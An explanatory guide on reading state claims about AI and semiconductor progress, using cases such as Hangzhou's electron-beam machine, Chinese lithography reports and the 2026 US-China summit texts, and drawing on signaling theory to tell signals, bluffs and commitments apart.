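# How to Read State Claims About AI and Chip Progress: Signals, Bluffs and Commitments

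## What state claims about AI progress are, and three ways to read them

In August 2025 the Hangzhou Municipal Government celebrated a new chipmaking tool on its website, in *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025). By then, engineers in Shenzhen were testing a prototype of a far more important machine in a laboratory where recruits worked under false names. The outside world learned of the prototype only that December, from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

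A state claim is a public statement by a government, a state media outlet or a state-backed body about its own country's technical progress. The Hangzhou page is one example. There was no state claim about the Shenzhen machine, because its builders kept silent and the news came from unnamed people who talked to reporters. Anyone judging a rival's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has to consider both the claims and the silences.

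### Who makes the claims

In China, city and provincial governments make state claims about AI, as Hangzhou did, and so do ministries, official spokesmen, state newspapers and state-owned firms. In the United States, they come mostly from federal officials. In mid-May 2026, during a summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was "in the lead" in AI, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the two countries "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), which the Chinese government posted on its website. Bessent put the United States ahead and Guo put the two countries level, but neither gave any measure of the distance between them.

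An official's remark about a rival falls outside the definition. In November 2026 Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip stack, meaning domestic chips and what it takes to produce and use them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His estimate needs the same scrutiny as a boast, because he was defending restrictions on chip sales to China in the same interview, and a long Chinese lag makes those restrictions look successful.

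Some news of state-backed progress has no official speaker. On July 27, 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that an unidentified state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making advanced lithography machines, the tools that print circuit patterns on chips. Shares in ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, fell 8 percent. The next day the state newspaper China Daily covered the foreign report and the drop in American chip shares in *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough*. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a story The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna has two shareholders, both state-owned. It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. A state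 newspaper that repeats a foreign report has not vouched for it, so an analyst who files the episode under "China claims" is attributing to China a claim that no official made.

### The technical minimum

State claims about AI progress cover chipmaking tools, chips, computing capacity and AI models, each of which depends on the one before it. Better tools make denser chips, more and better chips provide more computing capacity, and that capacity limits which models a country can build and how many people can use them.

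Chipmakers build chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. A process node, such as 7 nanometres (nm), is the label for a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means denser circuits. The number no longer measures any one part of the chip, so two companies' "7 nm" chips can differ.

Lithography prints the pattern of each layer of a chip. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the older method and is still widely used. Its immersion version puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of a much shorter wavelength, and chipmakers need it to make the most advanced chips efficiently. Only ASML sells EUV machines, which cost around $250 million each. The Hangzhou tool draws circuits point by point with a beam of electrons, which suits research but is far too slow for mass production.

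A chipmaker without EUV can still use DUV to reach advanced nodes through multiple patterning, exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of misalignment. China did reach 7 nm without EUV, but it used DUV machines stockpiled from ASML, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* by Jacob Wentz and Anita Lin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The claim "China makes 7 nm chips" was therefore true, but it didn't show whether China could make the machines.

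It also did not include the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large AI chips. At a yield of 20 percent the factory gets 12 usable chips, and at 80 percent it gets 48, while the processing costs about the same. Announcements rarely include yield figures. After the reports about Aishengna, analysts at JP Morgan Chase warned that a handful of machines is a long way from high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield, throughput, reliability over thousands of wafers, and overlay, the precision with which one layer lines up with the next. ASML built a working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came 18 years later, in 2019.

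For models, the main distinction is between training and running. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using enormous quantities of data, which for a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the model takes computing power for every answer, so the total needed grows with the number of users. A country may be able to train an excellent model but lack the chips to serve it widely. Frontier models are the most capable of their time, and the frontier lag is how many months another model is behind them.

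US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Washington began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and in 2022 it imposed broad controls on chips and tools. ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. As of November 2026, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, a second-tier product. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. The controls affect nearly every claim in the field, because Chinese speakers have a reason to say they have failed and American officials have a reason to say they work.

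### Signal, bluff and commitment

A signal is a statement or act meant to change what others believe about the sender. Huawei launched its Mate 60 Pro phone, which ran on a processor made in China, around the time of a visit to China by Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary. CSIS treats the timing as a message that China had got around American export controls. That is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't show what Huawei intended.

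States can signal intentions as well as capabilities. One game in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may soon gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI. The state tries to convince a rival that it would not use the advantage against the rival's sovereignty, because a frightened rival might strike first.

A bluff is a claim to a capability or intention that the speaker knows it lacks. A ministry would be bluffing if it announced mass production of 5 nm chips while its own reports showed that hardly any of the chips worked. Outsiders seldom see such reports. A claim can also be false without anyone lying. For example, an engineer reports a successful test, a press officer writes that the machine equals its foreign competitors, and a minister repeats the phrase in good faith. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which deals with AI companies that advertise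 their good intentions, likewise cautions that "deceptive signaling" sounds more deliberate than it need be. An analyst who finds that a claim is false therefore still needs evidence about what the speaker knew before calling it a bluff.

A commitment is a claim or promise that gives the speaker something to lose by acting otherwise later. Official talk of self-sufficiency in chips committed Beijing to very little while Chinese firms could still buy American ones. Then, as CSIS records, Beijing barred its technology firms from buying Nvidia chips that American rules still allowed. If domestic chips turn out too slow or too scarce, those firms suffer, and the government can help them only by admitting the shortfall. In November 2026, Bessent was still noting "a paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own stack. But order figures alone don't show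 whether Chinese firms are confident in domestic chips or are obeying a ban.

Signal, bluff and commitment describe different things about a statement (whom it is meant to influence, whether the speaker believes it, and what the speaker would lose by going back on it), so one announcement can be all three. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, was promoting a prototype light source for EUV machines. The company said that 90 percent of the components were Chinese and promised a commercial product within three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), the source for this case, treats the publicity as Beijing's as much as the company's. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thought that such announcements could be aimed partly at persuading Washington that its restrictions are futile and should be lifted. That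 makes the announcement a signal. The promised date makes it a mild commitment, since investors and officials can hold the company to it. It would also be a bluff if the managers knew that they could not meet the date. The prototype's reported performance falls far short of commercial requirements, but that is consistent with either optimism or deceit.

Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University gave Jo a more domestic explanation: state-backed projects are under pressure to produce results, and a publicised prototype attracts money. CSIS likewise says that local governments, universities and firms compete for Beijing's attention, and that good news brings them recognition and funding. The Hangzhou machine fits this account well. A second official page, the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (2025), credits the machine to a Zhejiang provincial industrial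 policy and closes with the plans of the district where it was built, which would be of little interest to readers in Washington.

A pitch to a ministry is a signal to that ministry. For a foreign government, it is not a signal, a bluff or a commitment, because it carries no message, deception or promise directed abroad. Observers find this hard to accept because people are inclined "to assume intentionality where none exists", according to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, an essay on how states read one another. CSIS leans toward assuming intent when it moves from local officials seeking grants to a Chinese "signaling strategy" that thrives on ambiguity. Grant-seeking alone would produce a steady stream of inflated announcements, some of which would coincide with periods of tension by chance.

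### Two errors

Governments act on these readings. The United States and China are each deciding how fast to build, what to withhold and what to offer based on what they think the other can do. Bessent justified holding AI talks with China at all by saying that the United States was ahead, so an American policy rested openly on an estimate of its rival. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) describes the talks as the first official ones on AI since May 2024. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they are meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Competition has continued alongside the talks, and the November chip restrictions came in the same week as a meeting between the two presidents.

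A government can go wrong by believing a false claim. If it mistakes a laboratory prototype for a production line, it may rush its own programmes, or conclude that its export controls have failed and drop them. Ahn reads some of the announcements as attempts to provoke this kind of response.

A reader can also go wrong by dismissing a true claim. Ahn recalled the stir a few years ago when China claimed to have developed an ArF lithography machine, a type of DUV tool, and said he had yet to hear of its use in mass production. Doubt about that claim was reasonable. But immersion DUV machines are ArF machines, and Reuters' source says Aishengna, which has taken in teams from China's existing lithography firms, is now building them. The source also says the machines need more testing and remain far from ASML's standard. A reader who dismissed the whole effort because the early announcement was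 inflated would have been unprepared for this development in July 2026.

Dismissing loud claims can lead analysts to underestimate progress that nobody has announced. CSIS sensibly played down the Hangzhou machine, but it also called EUV systems "firmly out of reach" for China. The Shenzhen prototype was already generating EUV light, although it had not yet made a working chip.

Checking whether a claim is true is not enough, because a true claim can still mislead. Ahn's example was Esol, a South Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection equipment. Someone could accurately announce that a Korean firm had built an EUV light source by a distinct method and printed a pattern with it, but this would mean little for commercial chip production. A reader misled by the announcement would have inferred more from it than it stated.

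The more proof a government demands, the fewer false claims it will accept, but the more true claims it will reject. How much proof is enough depends on the decision. An official who is asked to relax export controls because China has supposedly made them pointless can usually wait some months for evidence. A negotiator whose position assumes a long lead has more to lose from dismissing a report that the lead has shrunk, and should start checking on much weaker evidence.

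## Record who said what, to whom and in which words

Every test of a claim starts from its exact words, which foreign readers rarely see. They get a translated headline or a paragraph in a wire story, where a translator or editor may have changed the number, the speaker or the reported stage of the work. An analyst should find the original-language text and save a copy, since officials can edit or delete a web page. CIA analysts worked from the wording of Soviet broadcasts for similar reasons during the Cold War.

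The record can be short, but it should include the speaker's name and rank, the date, the audience, the exact quantity claimed, and the stage of the work (planned, prototype, in testing, or mass production). Rank shows whom the speaker can answer for; a city government cannot speak for the central government in Beijing. The audience usually has to be inferred from the language and place of publication. The quantity needs its unit and the name of anything the speaker compares it with. The stage needs the most care because consecutive stages can be many years apart, as they were for ASML's EUV machines.

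Chinese announcements use a few words for these stages that even a reader with little Chinese can look for: 样机 (prototype), 测试 (testing) and 量产 (mass production). Officials use 突破 (breakthrough) for both finished work and goals, so a reader can't use it to identify the stage.

### The Xizhi machine

Hangzhou's electron-beam machine makes a good exercise, because the officials gave precise figures and a precise stage. They named it Xizhi after Wang Xizhi, a calligrapher of ancient China, since it writes circuits much as a brush writes characters. CSIS quotes the central claim in English, and the record looks like this:

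| Entry | Xizhi |
|---|---|
| Speaker and rank | Hangzhou Municipal Government, a city authority |
| Date | August 2025 |
| Audience | Readers of the city's website, which has English pages; probably also provincial and national officials |
| Quantity | "a precision of 0.6nm and a line width of 8nm" |
| Stage | Entering application testing |
| Missing from those words | Speed, test results, number of machines |

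The English pages are the city's version for foreigners, so the record stays incomplete until the Chinese announcement stands beside them.

Line width is the thickness of the finest line that the beam can draw. "Precision" is vaguer and could mean how accurately the machine places its beam or how well one pattern lines up with the next, so an analyst should record the word without choosing a meaning. Neither figure is a process node. The "8nm" here is the width of a real line, so a reader shouldn't rank the machine just behind the factories that make 7 nm chips. ASML also gives 8 nm as the resolution of its newest EUV machines, and that flattering comparison is fair only for the fineness of the lines.

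Chipmakers need to print fine patterns quickly. An EUV machine projects a whole pattern from a mask, a master copy of the circuit, and prints more than a hundred wafers an hour. Xizhi has no mask, and its beam writes the pattern point by point. A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, holds about 1.1 quadrillion spots measuring 8 by 8 nm. If the beam exposed 100 million spots a second and the pattern covered half the wafer, one layer would take about two months, and an advanced chip has dozens of layers. A beam a thousand times faster would still need an hour and a half for a layer that an EUV machine prints in less than a minute.

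Because electron-beam machines need no mask, laboratory engineers can change a design without paying for a new master copy. Electron beams also draw the masks that other lithography machines use. CSIS therefore considers Xizhi a real gain for Chinese research institutes, which could not get such tools under export controls, but says it does not rival ASML.

"Entering application testing" implies that a machine exists and that someone is starting to try it on the kind of work users would give it. It does not mean that the machine has passed, or tell us who is testing it, how long the trials will last, or whether anyone will buy one. CSIS describes Xizhi as China's first "commercial" electron-beam machine, but at this stage readers can safely take "commercial" to mean only that the builders intend to sell it.

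The headline on the city's English page called Xizhi the first "homegrown" machine of its kind. That is a bigger claim than "first commercial", because a single earlier machine in any Chinese laboratory would disprove "first homegrown" but not "first commercial". Chinese media went further and presented Xizhi as a way around American export controls and ASML's near-monopoly. The officials' figures don't support that, so the record should list this claim separately and attribute it to the media.

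### What speakers gain at home

The record should also note what the speaker stood to gain. Chinese cities, universities and firms compete for Beijing's favour and the large sums that come with it. Beijing has announced a $43 billion investment in domestic EUV lithography alone. CSIS argues that spending on this scale, with little regard for efficiency, produces duplicate projects and "rotten tails", ventures that keep their political backing after they have stopped making technical sense. Such ventures have a strong incentive to announce milestones.

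The same pattern appeared in autumn 2022, after Washington restricted sales of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Cao reported in *Tech war* that a rush of Chinese start-ups claimed breakthroughs. Xiangdixian, a chip designer in Chongqing, unveiled a 12 nm graphics processor and announced on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, that it had "reached an internationally advanced level". Its head, Tang Zhimin, credited the Chongqing government's support. Moffett AI, in Shenzhen, said that its S30 chip had twice the computing power of Nvidia's A100 and 1.2 times that of the H100. But the S30 was built for running models, while Nvidia's near-monopoly was in chips for training them, so an analyst would still have had to ask which task Moffett's figures described.

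Such claims can deceive officials as well as foreigners. In February 2003 Chen Jin, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, unveiled Hanxin, which he said was a Chinese-designed digital signal processor, a chip that handles sound, images and other signals. A panel of eminent Chinese experts judged that it met an advanced international standard, and state bodies then gave Chen more than 100 million yuan for research, according to Chinese press accounts. The chips he had shown were in fact made by Motorola, and workers had sanded off the original markings and replaced them with Hanxin's. An anonymous accuser exposed the fraud on a university web forum in January 2006, and the university dismissed Chen that May after an official investigation.

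For three years, any official who praised Hanxin was repeating a falsehood in good faith. A listener could infer from his rank how much the government believed in the chip, but not whether anyone had opened one. A record of a technical claim should therefore list who examined the object, and how, separately from who announced the claim.

American speakers have incentives both to claim a lead over China and to say that the lead is small. The White House website lists "Lead the World in AI" as its first priority, so an official who said China was ahead would be admitting that the policy had failed. Bessent's remark that the United States was "in the lead" fits that interest. An agency that wants a bigger budget or tighter export controls has reason to say that China is close behind. A company that wants to sell chips to China can make the same claim to argue against controls, because they look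 pointless if the lead they protect has nearly gone.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, said in 2025 that China had made "enormous progress" and added: "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." Huang doesn't speak for a government, so this was not a state claim, but he was addressing policymakers. In April 2025 the Commerce Department had begun requiring a licence for sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet the export rules. Huang lobbied President Trump in person, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. He warned that Nvidia would lose $5.5 billion and argued that the United States needed the exports to keep its lead in AI. In July Nvidia announced that the licences would be granted.

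Huang did not say what he was measuring, and how far China lags depends heavily on the measure. Blablová and Rahman found that in mid-2025 Nvidia's B200 had three times the computing power of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. The gap had been about tenfold in 2018, which supports the claim of "enormous progress". The gap in supply was wider. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally. Of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. Blablová and Rahman concluded that China would stay at least one generation behind unless export controls eroded or Beijing solved several hard problems in record time.

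Their optimism about the speed at which a chip reads its memory needs the same care. They suggest that China could draw level as soon as the next generation of devices. But they put that speed at 8 terabytes a second for the B200 and 3.2 for the 910C, with Chinese chips improving by 24 percent a year and others by 13 percent. At those rates, drawing level would take about ten years. So "close" was a defensible description of where Chinese chip design was heading, but it was wrong about the computing power that Chinese firms could actually get from Chinese chips.

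A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and listeners find motives easily. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in 2026 for stricter regulation of advanced AI, each government at first thought his warnings were meant to help the other. Trump spoke of a "sick conspiracy" to hand China an advantage, and Beijing of "fearmongering" that would favour the United States. They could not both have been right about whom Amodei was serving, and neither accusation was relevant to whether the danger was real.

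### Two accounts of one summit

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, and afterwards each government issued its own list of results. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) went online at 11:29 p.m. on Friday, Washington time. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), followed a little over four hours later. AI is the seventh of its eight numbered points.

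Xinhua then published two English versions. *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) was a news story. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published three hours later, was a full numbered list. The later version is the better one to quote in English because China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) carries the same title. The American wording below is the AI passage as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

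| Point | White House, in The Korea Times | Xinhua, Chinese | Xinhua, later English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 (China-US AI dialogue) | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | "established" | 同意建立 (agree to establish) | "agree on the establishment of" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | Risks and benefits related to AI | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
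| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November this year | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | 沟通渠道 (communication channel), for AI incidents | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two English texts are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. Either the governments had agreed on an English draft, or Chinese translators matched their version to an American text that was already public. The word "bilateral" suggests that someone worked on the English wording, because the Chinese text has no equivalent.

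The remaining differences are small but usable. In the American account the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese one the two sides have agreed to set it up. But both governments wrote of a "next" meeting, and Xi had told Trump on the Thursday that they could "continue" AI dialogue. The American text has "by November" and the Chinese text "in November", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording. A negotiator who wants to hold Beijing to a date should quote the Chinese text, because it commits Beijing to a particular month.

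On tariffs, by contrast, the Chinese wording is firmer. In the Chinese list, the leaders endorsed an "arrangement" for reciprocal cuts on $30 billion of goods, while the Americans recorded a consensus on "recommendations" for better tariff treatment. Each government may have chosen the stronger word where it most wanted credit, but two examples are too few to show a habit.

The largest difference between the American and Chinese accounts is an agreement that only the American one includes. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list has no such agreement, and Xinhua kept using 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI. *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026)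 quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson as saying on September 26 that China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", which does not commit China to using the term. An American official who tells a Chinese counterpart "you agreed to this term" is relying on Washington's account alone.

The new name can also mislead readers of American documents. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses human beings, and many of them fear it. Trump's reason for the change was that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". On September 29 he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the same day under a title about inaugurating "The Era of Super Intelligence". The order changed only the terminology, although the title reads like a claim to a new capability. A Chinese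 analyst who translated "SI incidents" with 超级智能, the usual Chinese for superintelligence, could make Washington appear to admit that it had built such a system and that it was causing accidents. An automated count of the phrase in federal documents would show a surge in the autumn of 2026 that has no technical cause.

### How errors get into the record

Chinese verbs have no tense, so a translator often has to supply one. The last item on the Chinese summit list welcomes the pandas in a phrase that doesn't specify whether they have arrived. In Xinhua's first English version, the United States welcomes their "upcoming arrival", and in its second, "the arrival". The difference matters little for pandas, but with a lithography machine it would determine whether readers think a factory is waiting for the tool or already has it. A writer can mark the future with the character 将 (will), as Xinhua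 did for the November meeting, but a headline writer short of space may drop it.

Headlines and paraphrases add meaning even when nobody translates. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) uses "safety" in its title, a word that appears in neither government's passage on AI. The article refers more accurately to a channel for AI-related incidents. ChinaTechNews reported the foreign ministry as adding that international partners "should adjust to emerging realities", but in the quotation that follows, the spokesperson said only that all parties "can build on the latest developments" to strengthen exchanges. Analysts should copy the quoted words and treat the rest as the reporter's interpretation.

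State media can also turn a company's announcement into what looks like a national one. On September 21, 2026 the state-run Global Times published an article by Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*. It puts work at very different stages under one headline:

| Company | Claim | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT | Fifth-generation platform for memory chips | Mass production, announced the day before |
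| MetaX | C600 processor, made entirely with domestic processes | Mass production since May |
| Naura | New etching method for future memory chips | Developed; no use in production mentioned |
| Huawei | Ascend 960DT AI processor | Planned to be ready in the first quarter of 2027 |
| MetaX | C700 processor series | In design and development |

The headline is a state claim because a state newspaper chose it, but the entries remain company claims. The official in the article is also its most cautious speaker on this point. Li Chao, of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, had promised in August a stronger push for "decisive breakthroughs" in the most important chip technologies. He was describing a goal. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, called the momentum "unstoppable", while Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told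 the newspaper that China still lagged in advanced manufacturing.

Old claims are also repeated as if they were new. According to CSIS, rumours that China could make 5 nm chips circulated for years, although others had disproved them. A reader who sees such a rumour four times may count it as four pieces of evidence, when it is one claim that has already been refuted. MetaX's C600 entered production in May but was cited again in September as part of that month's momentum. Xinhua reported in May 2026 that the two countries had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, so the September agreement to establish one was only partly new.

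The remedy is to find the earliest appearance of a claim and record that date beside the latest one. Comparing the two also shows whether the claim has changed. In September, Huawei brought the target date for the 960DT forward by three quarters. If the chip appears by the end of March 2027, an analyst who kept the original date can credit the company with an acceleration. A release that summer would look like a missed deadline to anyone who had kept only the new date, even though it would still be ahead of the original plan.

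## Ask what the claim cost the speaker

When Xiangdixian called its graphics processor internationally advanced, that was cheap talk, a statement that costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false. Cheap talk is often accurate, but a company with a bad chip can make the same claim as a company with a good one, so readers can't tell the two apart from the claim alone.

Since about 1970, economists and political scientists have studied when a listener should believe someone who has a reason to exaggerate. Their answers help in judging state claims, but they have a major limitation. The political scientists mostly asked what a rival would do, such as whether it would fight, whereas a claim of technical progress is about what a country can do.

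### What free words can tell

Frechette (2017) presented an experiment in which a ball is drawn from an urn with two blue balls and one red one. A receiver has to guess the ball's colour after hearing from a sender. The receiver wins $2 for a correct guess, and the sender wins $2 whenever the receiver says "red". In theory, a sender who is free to say anything will always say "red", so the receiver learns nothing and guesses blue, which is right two times in three. Under another rule, the sender may tell the truth or send no message, but may not lie. A sender with a red ball will then show it, so the receiver can treat silence as blue. A chipmaker is in the sender's position if it wants the world to admire its product regardless of quality, so outsiders learn from it only what they can verify.

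Few speakers are so one-sided. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied speakers who want to exaggerate by a limited amount. Suppose a ministry knows a factory's yield, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and wants foreigners to believe a figure 10 points too high. If they took its figures literally, it would add 10 points. They would learn to subtract 10, it would add 20, and soon no precise figure would mean anything. A broad statement can still be informative. If the ministry says only that the yield is "low" (under 30 percent) or "high" (over 30), foreigners will guess the middle of the range, 15 or 65. With a true yield of 20, the ministry would like them to believe 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, it truthfully says "low". With a true yield of 40, it truthfully says "high". If it wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even "low" and "high"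 tell foreigners nothing. So when nobody can check the figure, "73 percent" from an interested speaker deserves no more weight than "high".

Public claims have several audiences, and Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second audience can keep a speaker honest. Suppose a company knows whether its chip works. If Washington believes it does, export controls look pointless, and the company gains 2 whether or not the chip works. If Chinese data centres believe it, they place orders, which earn the company 3 if the chip works but cost it 4 in refunds and lost business if it doesn't. Washington has no reason to believe a private message, because the company gains 2 either way. A public announcement is believable, because the company gains 5 if the chip works and loses 2 if it doesn't.

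If a ministry replaces the data centres and awards grants based on the announcement without ever checking it, both audiences reward the claim whether or not it is true, so having two of them no longer helps. Chinese cities and start-ups that compete for Beijing's money are in roughly this position. An analyst should therefore look for a listener whom the speaker would regret misleading, such as a customer waiting for delivery. Readers of an English-language web page usually don't qualify.

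### When a price separates the sincere from the rest

Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market shows how a listener can learn something even when all speakers want the same thing. Employers cannot see which applicants are able, but they can see who has a degree. Suppose a degree is worth 10 in extra pay, and the effort of earning it costs an able student 6 and a weak one 14. An able student gains 4 by earning the degree and a weak one would lose 4, so only able students enrol. Employers can then tell from the degree who is able, even if, as Spence assumed, the course makes no one more productive.

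In general, a signal that brings a benefit B is informative only if it costs a sincere sender less than B and an insincere one more than B. Small changes in the numbers can destroy it:

| Benefit of being believed | Cost to a sincere sender | Cost to an insincere sender | Who sends the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 14 | Only the sincere |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | Both |
| 10 | 12 | 14 | Neither |
| 16 | 6 | 14 | Both |

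An observer can tell the senders apart only in the top row. When the costs are 6 and 8, both senders bear a substantial cost but the observer still learns nothing, so a high cost alone proves little. Raising the benefit from 10 to 16 also makes the senders indistinguishable, even though neither sender's costs have changed. Beijing's huge budget for EUV lithography probably has this effect on Chinese announcements. When a grant is very large, almost anyone will find it worth making a claim that only a serious laboratory would risk for a small grant.

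For a liar, the cost is usually the risk of exposure. If a lie is worth 10 and the penalty for being caught is 50, a one-in-ten chance of exposure makes the expected penalty 5, so the lie is worth telling. At three in ten, the expected penalty is 15 and the lie is no longer worth telling, so the same claim becomes believable. Chen Jin had reason to think exposure was unlikely in the Hanxin fraud, which nobody exposed for nearly three years. For any claim, it is worth asking how an outsider would discover that it was false, how soon, and what would then happen to the speaker.

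### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied this reasoning to convincing a rival state. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not a war follows. Or he can tie his hands by making a public threat that his own voters would punish him for abandoning. He is then punished only if the rival calls the threat and he backs down. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, although tying hands carries a greater risk of war. Sinking costs reveals a resolve that the leader already had, while tying hands gives him a new reason to follow through. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with distinguishing signaling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. Slantchev points out that military moves sink costs and tie hands at once.

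Costs can fall due now or later, and they can be fixed or depend on what the sender does next, which gives four combinations. Fearon had covered two of them. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, added the other two and called them installment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI.

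| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Military example | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Building facilities to test AI systems |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Running the base year after year | Keeping accounts of the chips in data centres |
| Tied hands | Later, and only for backing down | A public threat | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
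| Reducible | Now, but following through offsets some of it | Moving families off a base that war would endanger | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Installment costs, which a state pays over time, are easy to underrate. Quek estimates that running one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year. But the state can stop paying, so a rival will discount these costs.

Reducible costs may solve a puzzle that Robert Jervis raised in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. Jervis noticed that President Kennedy's gestures in the Berlin crisis of 1961 cost little and hardly improved the American military position, so rivals should have ignored them. Yet states send such signals all the time. Quek argues that Kennedy's fallout shelters and civil defence programme would have made a war less costly for the United States. Once Kennedy had paid for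 them, he had less to lose by fighting, so his threat became more believable. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Nikita Khrushchev received the report just before he wrote to propose a settlement. This is a good example but weak evidence on its own, because he had also heard that American forces were on high alert and that an invasion of Cuba was close.

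A CSET brief examined signals about military AI, American promotion of "democratic AI" that respects rights and privacy, and companies' releases of large language models. It warned that some signals are unintentionally costly. Talk of democratic AI, for example, can strain relations with partners who do not share those values and expose Washington to charges of hypocrisy. The brief defines costly signals as those that would hurt the sender if it backed down. That definition fits tied hands but leaves out sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. The brief also counts licensing rules for AI algorithms as a sunk cost, although companies would bear much of that cost, not the government sending the signal.

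*Demonstrating Restraint* uses the same four types and explains why they may fail when the potential gain is very large. An aggressive state that expected powerful AI to give it a decisive advantage could act peacefully for years, then stop once it had that advantage. In terms of the separating condition, B becomes so big that no ordinary penalty exceeds it. Intentions can also change. A promise that truly reflected one president's intentions may be a poor guide to the next president's, or to the same president's after he has gained overwhelming power. In the paper's account, modest reassurance may still be enough to prevent an attack if the rival is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible at all.

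### Showing an ability

CSET's examples all concern what a government or company will do with AI, and none would show an observer how good its AI is. The Cuban missile crisis illustrates the difference. American aircraft had photographed the Soviet missiles, but Just Security quotes military scholars who say that Kennedy's real question was how far Moscow was willing to go. Photographs could not show that, so he had to judge what Soviet actions had cost and what they had put at risk. A claim to have built a 5 nm production line is more like the missiles, because someone can check it by visiting the line or by buying a chip and opening it.

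Spending is poor evidence of ability, because a failing programme can cost as much as a successful one. Billions of yuan for lithography show that Beijing wants the machines and make success somewhat more likely, but they don't prove that a working machine exists.

The separating condition still applies to ability if the costly act is the demonstration itself. A factory that makes good chips can deliver a thousand for little more than the usual production cost. A factory that can't make them has to buy them elsewhere and disguise them, as Chen's workers did with sandpaper. Jervis called this kind of evidence an index, meaning evidence the observer believes the sender can't easily fake. The belief can be wrong, and a swindler who knows what evidence experts trust will forge it. Chen's expert panel presumably treated a physical chip as an index.

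A large audience of competent sceptics makes forgery harder. *You can't signal to rubes*, an online essay, uses the American moon landing as an example. A fake would have risked worldwide ridicule for the government, and the Soviet Union had good reason to look for one.

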